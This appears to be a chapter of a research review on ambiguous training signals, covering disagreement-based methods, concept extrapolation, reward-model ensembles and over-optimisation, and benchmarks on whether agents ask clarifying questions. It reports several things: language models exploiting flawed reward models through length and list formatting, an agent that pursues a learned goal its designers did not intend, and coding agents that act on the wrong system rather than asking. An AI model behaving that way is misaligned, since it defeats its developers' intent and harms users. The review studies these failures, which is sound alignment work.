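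With 64 unlabelled images in a batch and a lower bound of 10%, ACE selects three images for each pair of answers. Suppose that for a photograph of a tank on a cloudy day, the first head gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.3. The probability that the first answers "yes" and the second "no" is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If that is among the three highest in the batch, training pushes the first head towards "yes" and the second towards "no", so their slight disagreement becomes a confident one. If both heads give "yes" a probability of 0.99 for a tank on a sunny day, the same pair of answers has a probability of about 0.01. ACE doesn't train the heads to disagree on that photograph as long as three others rank higher, whereas D-BAT would push its second network to contradict the first.

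Daniels and colleagues prove that the intended pair of rules gets the lowest possible loss whenever each kind of disagreement is at least as common as its lower bound. With DivDis, this holds at only one mix rate (50% if "yes" and "no" are equally common under each rule), and with D-BAT only at 100%. But the proof doesn't show that other pairs get a higher loss, and Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training meets the same condition trivially.

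The tank rules show why it helps to require disagreement in both directions. Of the six possible pairs of rules, only "tank" and "sunny" each answer "yes" to some photographs where the other answers "no". "Tank or sunny", for example, answers "yes" to everything that "sunny" does. If the unlabelled photographs include all four kinds, a separate quota for each direction therefore penalises every pair except "tank" and "sunny". But separate quotas work badly when one kind of disagreement is rare. In the CelebA test at a mix rate of 50%, one kind made up 49% of the images and the other 1%. For such datasets, Daniels and colleagues use a single combined quota, which did better there but is less selective. If the four kinds of photograph were equally common, a combined quota of 25% would accept the pair "sunny" and "tank or sunny", since they disagree about every cloudy tank.

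Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlation, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. They used test labels to match each head to a rule, so the scores measure whether the methods found the rules, not whether a user could pick the right one. ACE with a lower bound of 10% beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10%. With a bound of 50%, it was best at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that, so a user still needs some idea of the mix rate to choose the bound. ACE's earlier result on the original Waterbirds used the bound of 50%. With the bound of 10%, worst-group accuracy was only 53.9%, hardly better than with ordinary training.

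A user can estimate the bound by trying several values and keeping the highest one that doesn't raise the loss much on held-out data. This gave a very strong signal on artificial images and a moderately strong one on real photographs. But it requires many training runs, and Daniels and colleagues chose the cut-off knowing the true mix rates. In the tests on tampered measurements, the two rules could disagree in only one direction, so ACE used a quota for that direction alone. On one of the two datasets, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method.

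### Armstrong's larger claim

Armstrong calls the general problem *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations where the features it was based on no longer go together. Physicists did this with the concept of energy when relativity replaced Newton's theory. In the AXRP interview, he put concept extrapolation at "the very center" of aligning AI with human interests. He argued that a system's model of the world changes as it becomes more capable, and that goals defined in terms of the old model will go badly wrong unless the system extends them too. Nobody can define human flourishing precisely for every possible future, so any definition would have to be extended. He thinks people have sometimes done this well, as when the principle that all men are created equal eventually led to votes for women.

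This is a better argument that concept extrapolation matters than that it can be done. Armstrong said that no theory shows it must succeed or must fail. He is hopeful about a system trained on videos of happy people. The goal "videos of happy people" will always fit such data best, but he believes that "happy people" fits almost as well, because a system with a good model of the world can easily consider that real people are behind the videos. He called this a strong belief that he had not proved.

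He also said that asking a person is only a "stopgap" for current systems, and that finding the right candidate may be harder than choosing it. The evidence supports his second point. The CoinRun agents had at least two wrong goals available, and Benoit and colleagues found that training more rules does not make up for a poor choice of method or data.

Filan's main doubt was about the number of candidates. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new length almost every day, so "value human happiness" fits all past evidence no better than "value human happiness until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then value the opposite". Armstrong agreed that the number of possible extrapolations is always huge and growing, and suggested combining them conservatively, much as the prudent agent does. Filan replied that a value and its opposite average to zero, which would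 leave the system indifferent to happiness.

Armstrong answered that for every candidate that reverses the value there is another that, say, doubles it. If the unchanged, reversed and doubled values have equal weight, the average is (1 − 1 + 2)/3, or two thirds of the original, so the system would still favour happiness. But this result depends on the choice of candidates and their weights. When Filan pressed him, Armstrong appealed to simplicity, to the absence of sudden reversals elsewhere in human values, and to what people say about how their preferences should behave. These amount to a prior over rules, which the learner in the breeze example also needed. Armstrong called conservative combination a placeholder and conceded that it doesn't really work for directly opposed values.

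A forum commenter on the CoinRun result doubted that the problem is as serious as Armstrong thinks. The commenter argued that an AI able to do science would notice that two goals fit its evidence and would ask or experiment, while an AI unable to do this would be much less dangerous. This assumes that a capable agent would treat its own goal as an open question. An agent that has already learned to go right might work out that its designers meant it to get the coin and still go right, because knowing what they meant does not change what it pursues. Christiano made a similar point about the brightness example, saying the hard part is motivating the learner to ask. In CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues built the question into their procedure, and the agent's goal changed only after further training on the chosen reward function.

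## Disagreement among reward models

In CoinRun, the game supplied the rewards. No such score exists for a language model's answers, so developers usually learn one from people's choices. They show a person two answers to the same prompt, record which one the person prefers, and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. A reward model is typically a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

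P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. In *best-of-n* sampling, they leave the language model unchanged, generate n answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

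### Helpful, long or agreeable

Suppose that in every recorded comparison, the preferred answer was more helpful, longer and closer to the user's own opinion than the other answer. Three rules, "helpful", "long" and "agreeable", each score an answer 1 if it has the named feature and −1 if it doesn't. All three score the preferred answer 2 points higher and predict the recorded choice with probability σ(2) = 0.88, so the comparisons give no reason to favour one rule over another.

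A comparison between a short, helpful answer and a long, unhelpful one would separate two of the rules, "helpful" and "long". The short answer scores 2 points higher under "helpful" and 2 points lower under "long", so its probability of being chosen is 0.88 under the first rule and 0.12 under the second. The average is 0.50, and the mutual-information score that BALD uses is 0.47 bits. If the person chooses the short answer, "helpful" becomes about seven times as likely relative to "long".

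Something like this has happened with real comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers attributed this to labellers under time pressure, who preferred copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy.

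### Scores without a common zero

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no probability, so the comparisons can't determine that constant, and two reward models may learn different ones. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the lowest or the median score in an ensemble meaningless.

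In the example, the "helpful" model scores the short answer 1 and the long one −1, while the "long" model scores them −1 and 1. Suppose the "long" model happens to add 10 to every score for this prompt, giving 9 and 11. The lower of the two models' scores is then 1 for the short answer and −1 for the long one, so the short answer wins. If the "long" model subtracts 10 instead, the lower scores are −11 and −9, and the long answer wins. Adding 10 also raises the variance between the models, which should be 1 for both answers, to 16 for the short answer and 36 for the long one.

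Eisenstein and colleagues correct this by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))² during training, which pushes the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. One can also measure disagreement only on score differences or on the resulting probabilities.

### Ensembles with a shared ancestor

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble of reward models could choose useful comparisons for people to label. Every member started from the same 417-million-parameter pretrained language model, but had its own random final layer and trained on its own random half of the data. The pool held 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the ensemble considered 16 randomly drawn comparisons and received the human label for the one on which its members' predictions differed most, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained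 on randomly chosen comparisons, and two other selection methods did no better.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving labeled the data with a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew each label's true probability. They could then check whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, which explains 13% of the variation. They suspect the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Their learner could also choose only from existing pairs of summaries, and few of those pairs may have separated one plausible rule from another.

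Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used disagreement to avoid doubtful answers instead of asking about them. *Over-optimisation* occurs when a language model's scores keep rising while its answers get worse. To measure it, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, differing only in random seed, on its choices. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the choices, because human labellers often disagree about that much.

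They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose four members score an answer 3 and the fifth scores it −2. The mean is 2, the lowest score is −2, and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the penalised score is 0. If all five members score another answer 1.5, the mean favours the first answer and the two conservative rules favour the second. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula,

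−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E averages over the possible scores r. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. Keeping the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1.

Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation under either conservative rule when they used best-of-n sampling with n as high as 12,500. Taking the mean did lead to over-optimisation when some labels were wrong. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model, but a single reward model needed one twenty times as large.

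### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human comparisons. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

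The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point for the summary data. Yet when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. In best-of-n sampling with the largest models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. An ensemble of reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

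Neither kind of ensemble removed the errors that its members had in common. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness with an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds, about half of its answers became lists. Training with three of the members individually had the same effect. Only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists, so the comparisons gave almost no reason to reward them. Summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Favoring longer summaries fitted the comparisons fairly well, and the members did not disagree about this rule enough to stop the language model from exploiting it.

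The two sets of results are compatible. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which didn't favour any particular wrong rule, so different ensemble members could make different mistakes. Scoring answers higher for lists or length is a systematic error, and separately trained networks often share such errors because of simplicity bias.

More recent ensembles tend to share even more, because separate copies of a large model take a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three final layers on one network did about as well as three full reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten final layers, or heads, on a frozen model with 2,048 output features. The heads gave different scores despite having the same training data, but they can differ only in how they weight those 2,048 features.

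*RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, found that the size and starting point of the underlying model mattered most. It recommends starting from a model already tuned to score answers, which most earlier work did not do. This may make the uncertainty estimates more accurate, but it also means the models in an ensemble share more of their training.

### Three reasons for disagreement

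Reward models can disagree because they were trained on too few comparisons. People can also disagree, either because they want different things or because their choices are partly random. Suppose a hundred people compare the short, helpful answer with the long one and split evenly. Perhaps half of them want brief answers and half want detail, or perhaps they all find the choice hard and guess. Asking each person again on another day would help distinguish these cases, because people with settled preferences would mostly repeat their choices.

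| Source | What the ensemble predicts after many labels | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The same confident answer from every member | More labels where members disagree |
| People want different things | The share of people who choose each answer | Finding out who is asking, or for what purpose |
| Noise | A probability near 50% from every member | Clearer questions or more careful labelling |

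In the last two cases, every member would eventually give the short answer a probability of 0.50, so their disagreement would fall to zero even when users are evenly split on the question.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 200 comparisons on which annotators had disagreed, 100 from each of two datasets. The disagreements were often about answer length, formatting, personal taste, or whether and how the model should refuse a request. Some people do want longer answers, so a reward model that favors length is not always relying on a shortcut.

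*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, ordinary training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot that can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing this and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 units of value on average, but 80% of users prefer the answer that leaves it out, so the reward model learns to score mentioning it lower. More comparisons from the same users would not change this.

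*Distributional preference learning* gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In the simplest version this is a bell curve with mean μ and variance s², and the probability that answer a beats answer b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. The share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the means, called r², shows how much the visible text explains. In a test with Anthropic's comparisons, some labellers had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. For models trained on one kind of label, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. When Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed the two without saying which was which, it fell to 0.53.

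They also used the spread to penalise answers on which the two goals conflict. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that used a score near the bottom of each answer's range did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower (66.2%, compared with 68.2%). The method doesn't measure uncertainty caused by too little data, and it treats random choices as another kind of hidden context. It therefore separates the first row of the table from the other two, but not the second from the third.

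Several newer methods try to learn the conflicting preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits eight reward models whose votes should match the share of annotators who preferred each answer, and reports that the eight were distinct. *MiCRo* (2025) trains a mixture of heads whose weights depend on the context. On HelpSteer2, which rates answers on several qualities, the best head for each quality scored 0.811 on average, against 0.744 for an ordinary ensemble with a shared network. The heads had therefore learned different preferences, but a user would still need some way to choose among them.

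### Reweighting the heads

Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, who worked on DivDis, later helped develop HyRe, a way to make that choice with a few labels. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), HyRe trains up to 100 heads on one network without rewarding disagreement. Each head's output includes that of a fixed random network, which helps keep the heads different as they fit the same comparisons.

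All heads begin with equal weight. A user then labels a few comparisons, chosen at random or because the heads disagree about them, and HyRe gives head k the weight

w_k ∝ e^(−L_k),

where L_k is the number of those comparisons it gets wrong. Suppose the heads have learned "helpful", "long" and "agreeable", and on three labelled comparisons they make 0, 2 and 3 errors. Their weights become 84%, 11% and 4%. The final score is the weighted average of all the heads' scores.

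One mistaken label divides a head's relative weight by only about 2.7, so it can't eliminate the intended rule as it would in query by committee. The usual training loss works less well as L_k because a single confident error can make it very large. With ten labels, HyRe's accuracy on one set of comparisons about refusing requests was 71.3% when it counted errors and 62.3% when it used the usual loss.

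The next table shows how often each model agreed with people's choices in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Ensemble with equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| HyRe, helpfulness labels | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| HyRe, harmlessness labels | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned for helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
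| Fine-tuned for harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

The fine-tuned models show how strongly the two goals conflict in these data. HyRe improved with each kind of label, but it reached only 57.7% on harmlessness, compared with 73.3% for fine-tuning. Apparently no combination of heads that it found closely matched the harmlessness labellers' preferences. Fine-tuning requires far more labels and computation, but it can learn a rule that none of the heads contains.

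On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the original 2-billion-parameter model scored 88.4%. HyRe scored 86.5% with one label for each kind of test, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. The best possible weights, which Lee and colleagues found by using the test answers, would have given 93.1%. So the ensemble contained a better reward model than the original, but even ten labels for each kind of test recovered only part of the gain. HyRe did no better than weighting the heads equally on four datasets where the inputs had changed, for example because the photographs came from new places. Lee and colleagues suggest that HyRe works when the ambiguity comes from people's preferences and the heads already cover those preferences.

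### Which comparisons to collect

Gleave and Irving estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Researchers have therefore kept looking for better ways to choose comparisons, but the results are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method that first selects prompts on which the language model is uncertain and then filters pairs of answers by the difference in their scores. It found that random selection was hard to beat when both methods used the same number of labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also reports a negative result for selection by disagreement.

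The uncertainty estimates may be part of the difficulty. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) track uncertainty in a small number of directions in weight space instead of computing a posterior over all of a network's weights. They update this estimate after each comparison.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. The system collects answers from 30 language models, uses an ensemble of heads to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and selects one pair per prompt for labelling. The paper reports matching or beating earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. But the two best selection methods choose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and both beat a method that chooses pairs with the greatest uncertainty.

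Suppose the score difference could be anywhere from −2 to +2 for pair A, and from +2 to +4 for pair B. The first answer's chance of winning is then between 0.12 and 0.88 in pair A, and between 0.88 and 0.98 in pair B. To find out which rule people meant, a learner should ask about pair A, where "helpful" and "long" may give opposite answers. DeltaUCB, one of the two successful methods, would choose pair B because its highest possible probability is greater. Pair B may be a better training example for a language model, but every plausible rule predicts the same choice for it.

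Melikidze and colleagues also took their labels from a large language model instead of people. Similarly, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends only the uncertain pairs to a stronger model during training. Using a model as the judge makes questions much cheaper, but if the judge also favours long answers, its labels will be evidence against the "helpful" rule on the pairs that could have separated the two rules.

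## Language models given examples that fit several tasks

A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, but a pretrained language model can pick up a task from two or three labelled examples in its prompt, the text it receives as input. Two or three examples often fit several tasks. For example, a prompt might label "The bear is in the meadow" X and "The student is in the theatre" Y, then ask for the label of "The hiker is in the canyon". The answer is Y if X marks sentences that mention an animal, but X if it marks sentences set outdoors.

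### People and models on AmbiBench

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a benchmark of such prompts. Its six tasks come in three pairs: animals and locations, religious leaders and pronoun gender, and proper nouns and negation.

In one experiment, people and models saw two examples that fitted both tasks in a pair, then labelled a sentence to which the two tasks would give different labels. When the instruction left out the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing. People got every negation question right, perhaps because "not" stands out, but favouring negation would mislead them whenever the intended category was proper nouns. When the instruction named the category, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's largest models trained on human feedback came close,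 while smaller models and models without that feedback did poorly.

Another experiment used up to 20 examples in which the two features varied independently. After the first labeled example, two rules still fit, such as "X means animal" and "X means outdoors", and each further example has an even chance of ruling one out. After five examples, the chance that both rules still fit is 1 in 16. The model text-davinci-002 beat the 96 human participants, though both did considerably worse than an ideal learner. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling the model's performance superhuman, since the participants may have been tired or distracted.

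After training on 272 ambiguous prompts from four tasks, a model that had not been trained with human feedback improved enough to match text-davinci-002 on the two remaining tasks. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve its performance.

These models are long out of date, and the benchmark accepted only X or Y, so it couldn't show whether a model would ask which task was meant. A smaller test in the same paper shows why asking matters. The prompt gave two examples of commands that create online storage, both for people with Japanese names and both using a data centre in Japan. For other names, text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes changed it. It changed the location far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. A user couldn't have told from one finished command that the model had chosen between two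 rules.

### Where the second rule might come from

Taylor and colleagues had suggested active learning as a way to handle inductive ambiguity. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tried a very simple form of it, *uncertainty sampling*, which needs only one model, in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*. They trained each pretrained image or text model on a small labelled set, obtained labels for the inputs on which it was least confident, and trained it again with those labels added.

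On Waterbirds, with 5% of the training pictures mismatched (waterbirds on land or landbirds on water), uncertainty sampling reached random selection's final accuracy with a fifth of the labels. With the same number of labels, it was 11 percentage points more accurate on average and about 25 points more accurate on mismatched pictures. It selected mismatched pictures for labeling far more often than chance would predict. The savings were smaller on other tasks, where random selection needed 1.8 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling to identify animals in wildlife-camera photographs, 1.6 times as many to detect people in pictures where buildings were a shortcut, and 1.3 times as many to predict the star ratings of product reviews.

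Networks of the same design without pretraining gained nothing from uncertainty sampling, and sometimes did worse with it. The two-weight model of gradient starvation may explain this. Its easy feature supplied 4.95 of the margin of 5, so the output on a mismatched input is 4.95 − 0.05 = 4.90. The network is then over 99% confident, and uncertainty sampling doesn't select the input. A pretrained network may already represent both birds and backgrounds. If each contributes 2.5, they cancel on a mismatched picture, the network gives each label a probability of 50%, and uncertainty sampling selects that picture.

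Tamkin and colleagues tested part of this explanation by training linear classifiers on the networks' internal features to recognise all four combinations of bird and background. Before any further training, these classifiers were right 40% of the time with a pretrained network and 31% without pretraining (guessing would score 25%). The gap was much larger for waterbirds on land (63% against 19%), which are among the pictures that separate the two rules.

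The cases where uncertainty sampling failed also fit this explanation. On tumour and satellite images, which look little like the pretraining photographs, it matched random selection or did worse. It also gave no advantage on the wildlife photographs when the model had pretrained on a smaller dataset. *Plex* (2022) likewise found that more varied pretraining data saved more labels, about 30% compared with 20%, though on ordinary image classification. None of these results directly tests whether the second feature causes the better questions. A direct test would remove the bird features from a pretrained network and check whether it still selects mismatched pictures.

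A model that has both features won't necessarily weigh them equally. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave language models prompts in which two features predicted the label equally well. On tasks with pairs of sentences, GPT-3 generally preferred shallow features of the wording, while models trained to follow instructions more often used the feature labelled in the original dataset. Gleave and Irving found that using disagreement between pretrained reward models to choose comparisons worked no better than choosing them at random.

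The savings on Waterbirds also seem to conflict with Chew and Wang's later finding that adding well-chosen labels to the training set helped no more than adding random ones. The size of the starting set may explain the difference, since Chew and Wang started with 4,500 labelled pictures and Tamkin and colleagues with 40.

### Choosing a question that splits the candidates

Uncertainty sampling chooses from existing inputs, but a language model can write its own questions. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use this ability in a method that resembles query by committee, with whole solutions in place of rules:

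1. The model writes several solutions that fit the request and any answers it has received so far.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. For each question, it works out what the user would answer if each solution were the intended one.
4. It scores each question by how evenly the answers divide the solutions.
5. It asks the user the question with the highest score.
6. It adds the answer to the request and repeats the process.

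The score is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of solutions that give answer k. This equals the BALD score when every solution gives a definite answer, because the average entropy of the individual predictions is then zero.

Suppose the army asks for a program that counts tanks from a written description of each photograph. The request doesn't specify whether to include friendly tanks, wrecked tanks or half-hidden tanks. These three yes-or-no choices give 2³ = 8 possible programs, all of which count a hostile, intact tank in full view. The table compares four questions.

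| Should the program count this tank? | Programs that give "yes" | Programs that give "no" | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, intact, in full view | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly, wrecked, half hidden | 1 | 7 | 0.54 |
| Friendly, wrecked, in full view | 2 | 6 | 0.81 |
| Hostile, wrecked, in full view | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

The model should ask about the hostile wreck first, because either answer leaves four programs. Questions about a friendly tank and a half-hidden tank then reduce the four to two, and the two to one. Starting with the tank that has all three doubtful features could identify the program in one question, but a "no" would leave seven.

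A question with more possible answers can provide more information. For example, a photograph could show one friendly tank, two wrecked ones and four half-hidden ones, with each tank otherwise hostile, intact and in full view. Each of the eight programs would give a different count from 0 to 7, so the user's count would provide three bits and identify the intended program. The user would have to consider seven tanks instead of one.

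Kobalczyk and colleagues give each sampled solution equal weight because the model's own probabilities may not match the user's wishes. They compared equal weights with the model's probabilities in a game where the model had to identify an animal by asking ten yes-or-no questions. The score, from 0 to 10, depended on how high the model ranked the right animal in its final list of guesses. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.2 with equal weights, 4.1 with its own probabilities, and 4.9 when it simply wrote one question at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.8 with equal weights, but it scored almost as high, at 6.6, when it picked the question it judged best out of five.

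They also tested the method on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder APPS. Each question was a test case for the user to confirm or reject. The table gives the share of programs that passed the hidden tests.

| Model and problems | Before any questions | Four ordinary questions | Four selected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | about 44% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
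| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | about 70% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, APPS | about 32% | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, APPS | about 36% | 62.9% | 75.3% |

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that selection helps stronger models less. That holds on HumanEval, but on APPS the stronger model gained more. Some of the improvement probably doesn't come from resolving ambiguity, since test cases can also help a model solve a clearly stated problem. The answers came from running a correct program, so they contained no mistakes. The method also has no way to detect whether a request is ambiguous or to determine when to stop asking.

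### When every sample agrees

Several tools for programmers try to detect ambiguity by checking whether sampled solutions behave differently, but Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that this often fails. In one of their examples, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that returned the largest number of either kind, whereas the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. Since every sampled program did this, comparing them revealed no ambiguity.

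Richter and Papadakis tested three models on standard programming benchmarks and on versions they had deliberately made unclear. On the MBPP benchmark, consistent agreement on a wrong program affected over 10% of the original tasks and over half of the unclear ones. The rate was 32% on the original LiveCodeBench tasks, but some of those cases may be ordinary errors on hard problems.

Drawing more samples gives only limited protection. If 59 samples all behave alike, one can be 95% confident that the model gives a different interpretation less than 5% of the time, but this doesn't measure how often users want that other interpretation. In the tank-counting example, if only 1% of the model's programs include wrecks, a set of 20 samples has an 82% chance of containing no such program, in which case the question about wrecks will score zero. Equal weights can't help then, because no sampled program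 includes wrecks.

Asking the model for varied solutions may help. In the animal game, Kobalczyk and colleagues measured how much information a fixed set of questions would give about the sampled animals. Asking for a diverse list raised the average from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten samples, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with thirty. A varied list of animals is also easier to write than a varied list of programs, which requires the model to think of the wrecks.

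### Do current models ask?

Noticing an ambiguity and asking about it are separate abilities. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognised ambiguous factual questions when told to look for them, but rarely asked for clarification when told to answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes research agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and continue, and agents that show no sign of having noticed. Stating an assumption lets the user correct it, but only after the agent has done the work.

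Agents differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user and office tasks with information removed. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came about halfway through the work on average. The tasks came from *LHAW* (2026), which instructs agents to ask for missing details but leaves them to decide whether anything is missing.

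*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and separated ambiguous goals from missing ones. In one task, the clear goal is an exact count of the lines in a file, the ambiguous goal is a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file without saying what to produce. The study ran 48 tasks in seven versions with five models and four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's context and tools. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. In some of those runs, the model stopped to ask a question and received no answer.

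Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the clear version. The estimated gain was larger for missing goals than for ambiguous ones. This fits a pattern in which agents ask when they can't proceed but guess when a plausible reading lets them continue, though the estimate also depends on how poor the replaced results were. The results for unclear constraints also fit this pattern. Such constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance with the intended restrictions by 73.0, and answering the agents' questions would have prevented few of the violations.

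How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so the model alone is a poor predictor of whether an agent will ask.

The potential damage from a wrong guess seems to have little effect on how coding agents act. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent configurations on instructions for managing computer systems. The agents acted on the wrong system mainly because the instructions left the target unclear, and cues about how much an action could affect had only a weak influence on their behaviour.

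Training can make models ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. An agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure, so the second is more informative. If vague and clear instructions were equally common, the agent asked unnecessary questions about roughly 18% of the clear ones.

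## Whether people can answer the learner's questions

Most of the methods so far rely on a person who can answer whatever the learner asks. In 1992, Baum and Lang reported that people could not do this for their handwritten-digit learning algorithm, which *synthesised* (constructed) its query images instead of choosing real ones. In earlier tests, they had used a second network to supply the answers, and a network can label any input. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, recount that a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7", and that people's answers were very inconsistent.

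### Questions at the edge of a concept

An efficient search can easily produce such blurs. Suppose a learner mixes an image of a 5 with an image of a 7 and looks for the proportion at which the label changes. If every answer is right, it can find this fastest by repeatedly halving the interval, as in the threshold example. But the first mixture is half and half, and later ones move closer to the point where people change their minds, so the learner asks most of its questions where the answers are least reliable.

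An unreliable answer carries less information than a reliable one. If two equally likely rules give opposite answers to a question, a reliable reply gives one bit. If the person replies wrongly with probability e, the reply gives 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The reply gives 0.53 bits when e is 10%, 0.12 bits when e is 30%, and none when the person guesses. A learner that assumes perfect answers would give all these questions the same score.

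Asking several people helps if their mistakes are independent, but not if they all make the same one. If each person is independently wrong 30% of the time, the majority of nine people is wrong only about 10% of the time. Angluin and colleagues study the related case of persistent errors, where repeating a question always brings the same wrong answer. They also consider a teacher who may say "I don't know", and in one version they accept a final rule that gives any label to the inputs the teacher couldn't label. This is reasonable for a blur, since nobody cares whether it counts as a 5 or a 7, but less reasonable for a camouflaged tank that the army's labellers couldn't make out.

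A disambiguating query can be a clear-cut case for every concept involved. In a clear photograph of a tank on a cloudy day, a person can easily see both the tank and the weather. The learner is uncertain only about which of them matters. The best questions therefore separate the learner's rules but are easy for a person to answer.

People can usually recognise what a real photograph shows, but none of the army's original photographs shows a tank under a cloudy sky, so a learner would have to construct such an image to ask about it.

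### Imagined behaviour

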